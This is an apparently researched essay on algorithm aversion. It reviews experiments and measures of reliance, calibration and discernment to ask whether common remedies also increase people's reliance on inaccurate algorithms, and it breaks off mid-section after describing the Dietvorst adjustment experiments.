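# Do remedies for algorithm aversion also increase reliance on inaccurate algorithms?

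## Algorithm aversion and the remedies proposed for it

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it make a mistake. An algorithm here is any mechanical rule that produces a forecast or recommendation, from a regression formula for university admissions to a machine-learning system that reads X-rays. Aversion makes decisions less accurate when the algorithm is better than the person who overrides it. Researchers have tried many ways to reduce aversion, such as letting people adjust the algorithm's answer or explaining how the algorithm works.

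Suppose a retailer's sales forecasters ignore a statistical model that is more accurate than they are. The retailer then lets them adjust the model's figures before they submit a forecast. They follow the model more closely, and their forecasts improve. Later, the retailer does the same for a new product line, where the model has little data and is less accurate than the forecasters. If they follow the model more closely there too, the remedy makes their forecasts worse.

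Most experiments on algorithm aversion cannot show whether remedies make people follow algorithms in proportion to the algorithms' quality or just follow them more regardless of it. The difference matters a good deal for people whose job is to catch AI systems' errors, since their value comes from the advice they reject. Reliance here means what people do with advice, whether they follow it, partly follow it or override it. Trust is an attitude, and it can rise without any change in what people do.

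### Losing confidence in the better forecaster

Algorithm aversion is a concern because simple formulas have a good forecasting record. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 forecasting studies, which found that algorithms did better than human judges, and a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 studies, which put their average advantage at 10%. People still often preferred the human forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that seeing mistakes makes people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person, and they ran five studies to test this.

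In the first study, 361 participants played the part of a business school admissions officer. They used each applicant's file to forecast how well the student had gone on to do, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly split the participants into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 applicants next to the true results, another made its own forecasts and saw the results, and a third did both. The control group skipped this stage. All participants then chose once whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for the next ten applicants, with a dollar paid for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

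The model was more accurate than the participants in all five studies. People made 15–29% more error than the model in the admissions task and 90–97% more when ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Yet in each of the four studies that varied what people saw beforehand, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five studies, 741 participants saw how accurate both the model's and the human's forecasts were, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model outperform the human. Those 610 were still among the least likely to choose the model. When only people who had seen the model outperform the human are counted, the effect is significant in three of the four studies but not in the smaller airline study (p = 0.11). The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, so attachment to one's own judgment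 cannot be the whole explanation.

Confidence ratings suggest that people avoid the model because seeing how it performs lowers their confidence in it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Average confidence in one's own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

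Some of the loss of confidence was justified, though. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 state ranks exactly right, while people who had watched it forecast expected about 15. The correct total works out to 6. Seeing the errors made people's expectations more accurate, but they then made the mistake of choosing the worse forecaster. A remedy that only restored their earlier confidence would also restore the inflated expectations.

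### How an advice-taking experiment runs

A single choice between model and human is a blunt measure of reliance. Many experiments use a finer one, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant makes a first estimate, then sees the advice, then gives a final estimate. The shift rate, also called the weight of advice, is the share of the distance to the advice that the person has covered:

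shift rate = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a value of 1 that the person adopted it outright.

A shift rate alone doesn't show whether a person was wise to rely on an algorithm. Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, then sees an algorithm's estimate of 163 and changes the guess to 152. The person has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the algorithm's estimate, a shift rate of 0.45. The man actually weighs 164 pounds, so the person's error has fallen from 21 pounds to 12. If a bad algorithm had instead estimated 103 pounds, the same shift rate would have lowered the guess to 125 and increased the error from 21 pounds to 39.

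The photograph and the 163-pound estimate come from Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), whose *Algorithm appreciation* is usually cited as the counterpoint to the work on aversion. They gave 202 people identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both labels were true, because the algorithm only averaged earlier guesses. The mean shift rate was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. The same pattern appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they guessed whom a stranger would find attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm than when it is said to come from a person. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment,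 and on average they predicted the opposite.

The two findings are more compatible than their names suggest, because participants in the appreciation experiments had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies also preferred the model or were indifferent if they had not seen it perform. Participants' choices also depended on whose estimate the algorithm was compared with. In a further experiment with the airline task, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own.

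People start out fairly willing to use an algorithm, and more willing than they are to use another person's advice. Whether this helps them depends on how good the advice is. In the photograph experiment the advice was only one pound off, so relying on it more was almost bound to improve accuracy. In a later experiment in the same paper, participants forecast whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016, and the advice put the chance at 12%. The sanctions came on 29 December, so anyone who had started above 12% lost accuracy by moving towards the advice. Logg and colleagues pooled this question with two others to compare accuracy. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, 70 national security professionals, who discounted all advice heavily, did worse than lay people on the pooled score. We can't tell from that score how the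 label affected accuracy on the sanctions question alone.

People respond only weakly to signs of quality. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 346 effect sizes from 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards advice from advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The 32% is a large shift towards advice that people had reason to think poor. These figures measure the effect of the advisor's description, not of the quality of the advice itself, and Bailey and colleagues warn that people may give too much weight to inaccurate advice that sounds good.

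### The remedies

The proposed remedies fall into a handful of families:

- Control over the output lets people change what the algorithm produces. In 2018 Dietvorst and his co-authors found that people relied more on a model when they could adjust its forecasts slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists a related idea, a choice over the algorithm that does the training.
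- Reassurance about errors gives people a reason to forgive them. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) tested a label that describes the algorithm as one that learns, and people used the labelled algorithm more.
- Explanations show people how the algorithm reaches its answers, on the theory that people avoid what they cannot understand.
- Accuracy information tells people how often the algorithm is right, or how far off it tends to be. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) cites earlier work in which such information raised trust significantly.
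- Prompts to check ask people to verify the advice, or to commit to an answer of their own before they see it. Designers use these mainly against over-reliance, which is following advice that one should reject.

The learning label addresses a belief already found in the 2015 studies. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that convincing people that models can learn might reduce aversion. Their suggestion doesn't distinguish between models that are updated and models that aren't. It could be good advice for a model that someone retrains every month, but if nobody updates the model, telling people that it can learn would be false.

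Taken together, the remedies do what researchers usually intend, which is to reduce aversion. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on interventions against aversion. They found an overall effect of g = 0.23, meaning that treated and untreated groups differed by 0.23 standard deviations. They sorted the interventions by whether they changed something about the human, the algorithm or the context. Changes to the context had the largest effect, at g = 0.55. In the photograph experiment, where the shift rate had a standard deviation of about 0.36, these two effects would raise the shift rate by about 0.08 and 0.20 respectively. The average remedy has a modest effect, smaller than the one Logg and colleagues got from the word "algorithm" alone (0.42 on a comparable scale).

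In this meta-analysis, an intervention succeeds if it makes people more willing to use the algorithm, whether or not they get better at deciding when to use it. This matters for the two approaches that Capogrosso and colleagues single out as most promising. Telling people how many others found the algorithm useful might carry some information about its quality, if those earlier users were able to judge it. Describing the task in more objective terms carries none, because the same description could accompany a good algorithm or a bad one.

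### Tests that used only good algorithms

One could still defend willingness to use an algorithm as a measure of success if the algorithms in these experiments should have been used more than they were. Mostly they should have been, so the experiments provide little evidence about reliance on inaccurate algorithms. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024) reviewed how earlier experiments had handled the algorithm's performance. Most of the studies on estimating and forecasting told participants nothing about it. Where researchers did inform participants, the algorithms were "always designed to outperform humans", a claim supported by three cited papers, including the 2018 study of adjustable forecasts.

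The definitions contain the same assumption. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, which covers 61 articles published between 1950 and 2018, defines aversion as reluctance to use "superior but imperfect algorithms". Because this definition covers only superior algorithms, any reduction in aversion is an improvement. *Preventing algorithm aversion* likewise argues that aversion does economic harm because algorithms often outperform humans, and proposes its label as a way to get people to use them more.

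Early experiments on algorithm aversion had good reason to use good algorithms, because showing that people are wrong to reject an algorithm requires one they would do better to accept. Using the same set-up to test remedies is a problem, because relying more on the algorithm is then the correct response for every participant, and any remedy that increases reliance counts as an improvement.

Suppose that without any remedy, half of all people choose the algorithm, whether it is good or poor. An indiscriminate remedy raises the share to 70% for both kinds. A quality-sensitive remedy raises it to 70% for the good algorithm and lowers it to 30% for the poor one. In an experiment with only the good algorithm, both remedies would raise the share by 20 percentage points and improve participants' earnings equally. A meta-analysis of such experiments would give both remedies the same effect size,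 and adding more participants or more studies of the same kind would not distinguish them.

A second limitation of the usual designs is that they don't test whether people can recognize a good algorithm's bad answers. In the first admissions study, the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, against $1.38 for their own forecasts, so even the model was within five percentiles of the truth less than a fifth of the time. Because participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten rounds, they could not follow the model on some applicants and overrule it on others. A remedy that persuaded more of them to pick the model would have raised their earnings even if they had no idea which of its forecasts were bad.

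Tse and colleagues identify a smaller group of studies that varied the algorithm's performance, including a 2007 experiment on X-ray luggage screening in which people relied more often on the more accurate systems. In most of these studies, participants had to infer the algorithm's overall quality from the outcomes they happened to see. In their own experiment, Tse and colleagues told participants the error rates, and one of the two algorithms performed worse than the participants did. But to learn how a remedy affects reliance on a poor algorithm, an experimenter has to vary the remedy as well as the algorithm's quality, observing people with a good algorithm and with a poor one, each with and without the remedy.

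## Telling better-directed reliance from more reliance

A remedy can change how much advice people follow and which advice they follow. An experiment that varies both the remedy and the algorithm still needs to measure these changes separately. Overall reliance is how much people follow advice on average, whether it is right or wrong. Discernment is how much more they follow right advice than wrong advice, or a good algorithm than a poor one.

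Suppose two doctors each use two diagnostic programs equally often, one that is right in 85% of cases and one that is right in 55%. The first doctor follows 70% of the advice from each program. The second follows 90% of the more accurate program's advice and 50% of the other's. Both doctors follow 70% of the advice overall, but only the second relies more on the more accurate program.

Engineers who study autopilots and factory controllers drew a similar distinction long before the research on algorithm aversion. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, as when the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours. Too little can lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.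 Lee and See use "resolution" for how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

Someone can be well calibrated on average and still have poor resolution. A person who trusts every system moderately will be about right overall if the systems are mediocre on average, but will trust the best ones too little and the worst ones too much. A training course that raises this person's trust in every system corrects the first mistake but makes the second worse.

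Lee and See also describe how specific trust can be, that is, whether it tracks a particular function of the machine or its capability from one moment to the next. This matters because discernment has two levels: telling a good algorithm from a poor one (the system level) and telling one algorithm's right answers from its wrong ones (the case level). A radiologist may know that a program is excellent without knowing which of its readings are wrong.

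A trusting disposition does not imply poor discernment either. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. They suggest, only as a possibility worth investigating, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

### When more reliance improves accuracy

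The simplest case is a person with no discernment at all, who follows advice at a rate *a* whether it is right or wrong and otherwise gives their own answer. Let *p* be the algorithm's accuracy and *h* the person's accuracy without it. The expected accuracy of the final answers is

accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·h

If a remedy raises the rate at which people follow the algorithm by Δa, accuracy changes by Δa·(p − h), where p is the algorithm's accuracy and h is the person's. More reliance therefore helps when the algorithm is more accurate than the person and hurts when it is less accurate.

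Suppose people are right 70% of the time on their own, and a remedy makes them follow an algorithm in 70% of cases instead of 50%. If the algorithm is right 85% of the time, their accuracy rises from 77.5% to 80.5%. If it is right 55% of the time, their accuracy falls from 62.5% to 59.5%. The remedy changes behaviour equally in both cases, and if people meet the two algorithms equally often, the gain and the loss cancel. A remedy that led people to follow the better algorithm in 70% of cases and the worse one in 30% would raise their accuracy by 3 percentage points with each.

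The formula also implies that, without discernment, accuracy always lies between *p* and *h*, so people can never do better than the better of the two forecasters. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) state in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if nobody can detect an AI's errors, people should always follow an AI that is better than them on average and never follow one that is worse. People can be more accurate than both forecasters only if they follow right advice more often than wrong advice.

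The rule assumes that whether people follow a piece of advice is unrelated to whether the advice, or their own answer, is right. It also assumes that the remedy leaves their own accuracy unchanged, which would be false if it made them put less effort into forming an answer. Finally, it assumes that all errors are equally serious, which is often untrue where people supervise AI systems. The rule still applies if the person and the algorithm sometimes agree. Whose answer counts makes no difference in those cases, so *a* can equally be the share of disagreements that the person settles in the algorithm's favour.

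It also applies only to answers that are right or wrong. With numerical estimates, a compromise can be better than either estimate. Suppose that a person's errors and an algorithm's are unrelated, that neither tends to estimate too high or too low, and that the algorithm's average squared error is twice the person's. The person does best by moving a third of the way towards the algorithm's estimate, which cuts their average squared error by a third. Moving two-thirds of the way gives no improvement, and moving further increases the error. So a higher shift rate can improve estimates even when the algorithm is less accurate than the person, as long as people don't move too far towards it.

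Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment allows a rough check of the rule. Participants judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict. The AI was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them. The 100 people who saw the verdicts without explanations were right 55.5% of the time on their own and sided with the AI in roughly 29% of disagreements. The rule predicts a loss of about 1.6 percentage points (0.29 × 5.5), and their accuracy fell to 53.94%. A fall that small could be chance, and the close match is partly luck, but the direction is as expected.

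The accuracy gap between people and algorithms varies widely by task. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments. In one, which also used fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. In another, which involved classifying book reviews as positive or negative, the AI was right 84% of the time and people 88%. By the break-even rule, a remedy that increased undiscerning reliance by 20 points would raise accuracy by 7.2 points in the hotel task and lower it by 0.8 points in the book task.

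### Four outcomes of following or overriding

Two very different remedies can look alike when judged by accuracy alone. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows this for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, where overriding the algorithm means giving the opposite answer. People decide correctly when they follow right advice or override wrong advice, and they make errors when they follow wrong advice or override right advice.

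Suppose an algorithm is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person follows it in 7 of 10. If the person follows exactly the seven right recommendations, all ten decisions are correct. If all three overrides fall on right recommendations, only four are. In general, when people follow a share *A* of the advice from an algorithm with accuracy *p*, their accuracy can lie anywhere between

|A + p − 1| and 1 − |A − p|

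so perfect accuracy is possible only when *A* equals *p*. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong should land, on average, at

accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·A

which plots as a straight line with slope 2p − 1. For the 70% algorithm followed 70% of the time, this comes to 58%. Schoeffer and colleagues then define a quality score, Q, as the position of the actual accuracy within the attainable range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

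They illustrate the framework with two hypothetical interventions. Their figures imply an algorithm that is right 70% of the time, which gives the following outcomes per 100 recommendations:

| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Override wrong advice | Override right advice | Accuracy | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention (50% followed) | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 | 50% | 0.5 |
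| Intervention that lowers following to 30% | 30 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 60% | 1 |
| Intervention that raises following to 90% | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 60% | 0 |

Both interventions raise accuracy by 10 points. The one that makes people follow the algorithm less often leads them to reject all of its wrong advice, but also a lot of its right advice. The one that makes people follow it more often leads them to accept all of its wrong advice, and accuracy improves only because the algorithm is usually right.

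The two interventions would look equally good if tested only with the 70% algorithm, but they differ when the algorithm is less accurate. Suppose the algorithm is right only 55% of the time and people follow its right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. They would be right about 69% of the time with the intervention that lowers following, but only 47% of the time with the one that raises it, which is worse than the 50% with no intervention.

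The slope of 2p − 1 is consistent with the break-even rule, where accuracy changes in proportion to p − h. Under that rule, people who reject the advice give their own answer, which is right with probability *h*. In Schoeffer and colleagues' set-up, an override is the opposite of the algorithm's answer, so it is right exactly when the algorithm is wrong. If people choose which answers to override without any discernment, an override is right with probability 1 − p. Substituting 1 − p for *h* turns p − h into 2p − 1.

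Schoeffer and colleagues consider only algorithms that do better than chance, so their no-discernment line always slopes upward. Following more advice can still make people with some skill of their own less accurate. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and never looks at the advice of an algorithm that is right 55% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, their answers will match the algorithm's 52% of the time by coincidence. In the framework, this person follows 52% of the advice with 70% accuracy, well above the no-discernment line. If they then adopt all of the advice, their accuracy drops to 55%.

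One weakness of Q as a test of remedies is that, for people who can't tell right advice from wrong, it falls as they follow more advice. With the 70% algorithm, Q is 0.5 when such people follow half of the advice and 0.3 when they follow 70%, so a remedy that made them follow more advice indiscriminately would seem to have damaged their judgment. Q also depends on the algorithm's accuracy, which is part of its formula, although Schoeffer and colleagues describe it as independent of accuracy. They use Q to compare two earlier experiments, with scores of about 0.29 and 0.53. People with no discernment would have scored 0.33 in one experiment and 0.43 in the other, which accounts for some of the difference. The gap between the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice avoids this problem because it is zero for anyone who can't tell them apart, however much advice they follow.

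### Counting only disagreements

Even that gap can mislead if it includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without the advice. In a yes-or-no task, a person who is right 70% of the time and never reads the advice will still match 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. The resulting 40-point gap could be mistaken for an ability to tell good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by using the judge-advisor system, which records people's first answers. They then leave out every case where the first answer agrees with the AI, and measure two rates:

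- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

Neither rate means much without the other. In the hotel review experiment, participants who saw no explanations had a relative self-reliance of 71.87%, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that they could recognize wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was only 29.59%. They switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (about 28% of cases) as when it was right (about 30%), so there is little evidence that they could tell the difference. People who rarely change their minds get a high self-reliance score whether or not they can spot an error.

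In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. This 14-point gap is in the right direction but modest. People who disagree with a correct AI are themselves wrong, and if they are less sure of their answers in those cases, part of the gap may reflect useful knowledge of their own uncertainty rather than an ability to judge the AI.

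People who are asked to answer before they see the advice may cling to their first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the advice together with the task, both for this reason and because many real decisions don't begin with an independent human judgment. Their version is closer to practice, but it makes it harder to separate people's discernment from their own skill at the task.

Another problem, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, is that diagnosing over-reliance by counting accepted errors can contradict the evidence from accuracy. Suppose that an AI gives 200 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 170 are right, and that a person follows 90% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. The person accepts 27 wrong recommendations and rejects 17 right ones, so most of the errors look like over-reliance. But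 only 156 of the final decisions are correct, whereas following every recommendation would have made 170 correct. Unless the person can get better at choosing which advice to reject, they should rely on the AI more.

Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the rate at which people follow the AI when it disagrees with them, and compare it with the rate of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information. They split the shortfall in people's performance into reliance loss, which comes from following too much or too little advice overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate the two, they imagine a second decision-maker who must follow the same share of the advice as the real person but picks the best cases in which to do so. Reliance loss is how much worse this second decision-maker performs than the ideal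 one, and discrimination loss is how much worse the real person performs than the second.

They applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from a US law school admission test with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation probably exaggerates the size of that loss, because it lets the ideal decision-maker act as if the outcome of each question were known, but a more conservative calculation led to the same conclusion. In a case like this, a remedy that brought overall reliance to exactly the right level would hardly improve decisions.

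Researchers haven't agreed on which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that used behavioural measures of whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or switch. Measures of appropriate reliance are probably rarer in the wider literature, because the review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

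Uneven attention to over-reliance makes remedies harder to judge. People who reject all advice never over-rely, so a study that reports only a fall in over-reliance can't show whether people judged the advice better or just became more suspicious of all of it. The terms also vary between schools. Raees and Papangelis found that switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance".

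### Ability to tell and readiness to accept

Most remedies that make people follow correct advice more often will also make them follow incorrect advice more often. Researchers can use signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, to test whether a remedy also changes how well people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs, and Berger and colleagues use it to analyse advice-taking.

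The theory assumes that each piece of advice leaves an impression of how sound it is. Right advice seems sounder on average, but the impressions overlap. The person accepts whatever seems sounder than some threshold. Two numbers describe the result. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong advice leave, and it measures the ability to tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold, and it measures the readiness to accept advice in general:

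d′ = z(rate of following right advice) − z(rate of following wrong advice)

c = −½ × [z(rate of following right advice) + z(rate of following wrong advice)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative criterion means the person leans towards accepting.

Suppose that when people disagree with an algorithm, they follow 80% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice. After a remedy, they follow 90% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice.

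| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Follow right advice | 80% | 90% |
| Follow wrong advice | 60% | 75% |
| Gap | 20 points | 15 points |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Criterion | −0.55 | −0.98 |

The remedy has made discernment worse if discernment is measured by the gap between the two acceptance rates. If it is measured by d′, the remedy has left discernment almost unchanged and made people more willing to accept advice of any kind. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the gap has to shrink as people approach accepting everything, since neither rate can exceed 100%, and only d′ allows for this. That adjustment assumes that the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, which can't be checked with a single pair of rates.

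Neither measure says whether people end up making better decisions, because that also depends on the algorithm. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of people who form an answer and then see the advice. If people follow right and wrong advice at the same rate, it reduces to the break-even rule. If the rates differ, and the errors of the person and the algorithm are unrelated, a remedy improves accuracy when

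p(1 − h) × (rise in following right advice) > h(1 − p) × (rise in following wrong advice)

For people who are right 70% of the time, the remedy in the table would raise accuracy by about 1 point with an 85% accurate algorithm and lower it by about 3 points with a 55% accurate one. The break-even point is now 78% rather than 70%. Because the remedy makes people follow wrong advice more often by a larger margin than right advice, it improves accuracy only when the algorithm is clearly better than the person. If researchers report both rates, readers can calculate the effect for any algorithm, which they can't do from a single discernment score.

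The best threshold also depends on how accurate the algorithm is. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use signal detection to score how well job candidates check an AI's work. If all mistakes cost the same, a person should reject a statement only when the warning signs are at least p / (1 − p) times as likely to appear with an error as with a true statement, where p is the probability that the AI is right. This ratio is 5.7 for an AI that is right 85% of the time and 1.2 for one that is right 55% of the time. So a person who detects errors equally well in both should override the less accurate AI on much weaker evidence. In these terms, system-level discernment means adjusting the threshold to suit the algorithm, and case-level discernment is d′, the ability to tell errors from true statements.

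Peh and colleagues warn that counting only the errors people catch rewards those who distrust everything, so their test includes true but surprising statements as well as false ones. They also adjust the hit rate for tests with few errors. A candidate who catches all five errors has a hit rate of 100%, for which *z* is infinite, so they add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors, which makes the rate 92%.

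Improving people's attitude toward an algorithm is not enough to raise d′. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists the ability to detect relevant cues as a precondition for monitoring an AI system, and notes that a poorly designed interface, too little time or a lack of training can hinder it. A remedy that makes people feel better about an algorithm gives them no new cues about which of its answers are wrong, so it probably makes their threshold more lenient and leaves d′ unchanged.

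### Crossing the remedy with the algorithm's accuracy

Researchers randomly assign people to four groups, which use either an accurate or an inaccurate algorithm, with or without the remedy. They need a group without the remedy for each algorithm because people may already respond to the algorithm's quality. For example, Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dunning and colleagues in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones.

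The key result is the interaction, which is the remedy's effect on following the good algorithm minus its effect on following the poor one. The table shows three hypothetical remedies. The good algorithm is right 85% of the time, the poor one 55%, and participants on their own 70%. Participants can't tell which of either algorithm's answers are right.

| Remedy | Following the good algorithm | Following the poor algorithm | Interaction | Change in accuracy, good / poor |
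|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | 60% → 80% | 40% → 60% | 0 points | +3 / −3 points |
| Quality-sensitive | 60% → 80% | 40% → 20% | 40 points | +3 / +3 points |
| Mixed | 60% → 80% | 40% → 50% | 10 points | +3 / −1.5 points |

With the indiscriminate remedy, people still follow the good algorithm more than the poor one, but the difference is no larger than it was before. The mixed remedy improves discernment and so counts as quality-sensitive, yet it leaves people with the poor algorithm worse off. A positive interaction is therefore not enough to call a remedy safe. One also has to look separately at the groups with the poor algorithm.

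The poor algorithm also has to be less accurate than the participants. If participants are right 70% of the time, an experiment with algorithms at 80% and 95% can show whether they notice quality, but more reliance would be correct in both conditions. Participants also need some clue to the difference, such as feedback on past cases or a stated error rate. Without one, an interaction of zero is weak evidence about the remedy, because no remedy could have helped people notice a difference they couldn't see. The experiment would still be a fair test of what happens when people lack such clues, as they may with a newly installed system.

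Such experiments also need about four times as many participants to measure the interaction as precisely as a simple two-group experiment measures a remedy's average effect. In a small study, an interaction that isn't statistically significant is weak evidence that a remedy works equally on good and poor algorithms, and it helps to know how large an interaction would still be consistent with the data. If the researchers also record whether each piece of advice was right, the same experiment can show how the remedy affects people's ability to tell each algorithm's right advice from its wrong advice.

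A 2022 image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, which Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, came close to this design. People received advice from a weak, medium or strong AI, either with the task or after giving their own answer. Schoeffer and colleagues combined the three AIs into one with an average accuracy of 59%. In the combined data, people who answered first followed the advice less and were less accurate. Because the reanalysis averaged over the AIs, it can't show whether answering first reduced reliance on the weak AI more than on the strong one.

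## Letting people adjust the algorithm's answer

The best-known remedy for algorithm aversion is to let people change the algorithm's answer before it becomes final. A forecaster who won't let a model make a decision may accept the model if she can correct figures that look wrong to her. More people do use an algorithm when they can adjust its answer. Whether they would also use one they should reject depends partly on why control appeals to them.

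In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016; journal issue 2018) draw on an older idea that people expect algorithms to make mistakes but think humans capable of perfection. If so, an algorithm's mistakes should bother people less when they can step in and fix them. In an earlier draft, they put more weight on algorithms' rigidity. People seem to believe that an algorithm is better on average but will get particular cases wrong where a human would spot the exception. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) suggest that control may instead satisfy a psychological need, in which case the feeling of control could be enough even if it changes nothing.

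These explanations imply different responses to a poor algorithm. People who want to fix mistakes should make more and larger changes when the algorithm makes more mistakes, provided they can recognize them, so their reliance would depend partly on its quality. Being free to adjust any algorithm can satisfy people who want to feel in control, so the remedy should make them more willing to accept both good and poor ones.

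### Small adjustments to a good model

In their first experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real high school students had ranked on a standardized mathematics test, in percentiles. Participants saw nine facts about each student. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. An average error of five percentiles or less earned a $5 bonus, which shrank by a dollar for each further five percentiles. There were four groups:

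- People in the "can't change" group had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's forecasts exactly as they stood. Only 32% chose the model.
- In the "adjust by 10" group, anyone who chose the model could move each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. Here 76% chose it.
- In the "change 10" group, anyone who chose the model could overrule it on 10 of the 20 students, by any amount, and 73% chose it.
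- People in the "use freely" group had no choice to make. They saw all the model's forecasts and could enter any number.

The three groups with some control made smaller errors than the "can't change" group and earned more. They did better because they used the model more, not because their changes improved it. In the "use freely" group, final forecasts were on average 8.2 percentiles away from the model's. Those of the "can't change" group, who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's, were 18.7 away. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people who see a model's number before forming an opinion take it as their starting point.

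The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much they could change the model's forecasts. When they could make no changes, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could change forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2.

A limit of 2 percentiles leaves almost no room to correct the model's errors. Someone who moved every forecast the full distance in the right direction would cut an average error of 17.5 percentiles by no more than 2. People who accepted the model with this limit moved its forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average. So a wish to feel in control explains the result better than a wish to correct mistakes, which suggests the remedy might also increase reliance on a poor model. This isn't conclusive, because each participant saw only one limit and may not have thought about how little it allowed.

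People also accept other people's forecasts more readily when they can adjust them. In a further experiment with 2,014 participants, allowing adjustments of up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing an earlier participant's forecasts by a similar amount, from 21% to 41%. The researchers described both sources as off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so the experiment did not test a less accurate source. But it suggests that being allowed to adjust advice of any kind makes people more willing to accept it.

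Control also seems to improve people's opinion of the model. In the third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned how large their errors had been, and then chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. They also rated its accuracy higher relative to their own. Both groups had used the same model, so its quality can't explain the difference. Feedback might explain some of it, because people who had only seen the model's forecasts hadn't learned how badly they would have done themselves.

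The errors in the second round show what each method cost:

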